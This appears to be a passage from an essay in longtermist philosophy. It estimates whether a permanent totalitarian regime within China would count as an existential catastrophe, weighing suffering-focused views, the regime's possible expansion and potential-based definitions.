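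Another way is to give suffering much more weight than happiness, as some moral views do. A totalitarian regime could then have a loss weight of 10 or more. Greaves points out that on such views, as on some person-affecting ones, early extinction may not be very bad. This undermines the usual test for an existential catastrophe, which is whether something is about as bad as extinction. Someone who held these views would need another benchmark, and a permanent tyranny over a billion people might well meet it.

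The third argument is about what the regime might do later. If an existential catastrophe is a large loss of expected value, a chance that the regime will one day dominate the world or most of space should count as soon as the regime is entrenched. A 20% chance of such control, at a weight of 0.5, would add about 10% to the expected loss. At a weight of 1, a 50% chance alone would reach the lower of the two thresholds. This is the strongest case for calling a national lock-in existential, but almost all of the loss then comes from the regime's possible expansion, which a count of its own subjects leaves out.

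Definitions based on potential, by contrast, can make the loss smaller. On the view that Forethought calls "no easy eutopia", only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what humanity could achieve, and many futures that look wonderful fall far short. If a free world would reach only a tenth of its potential, and a regime reduced that world's value by 2.8%, the loss would be 0.28% of the potential.

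If the regime stays within China's borders, "no" is therefore the better answer for any threshold near half. The loss would still be as large as if almost 800 million people had died at birth, roughly ten times the number killed in the Second World War.
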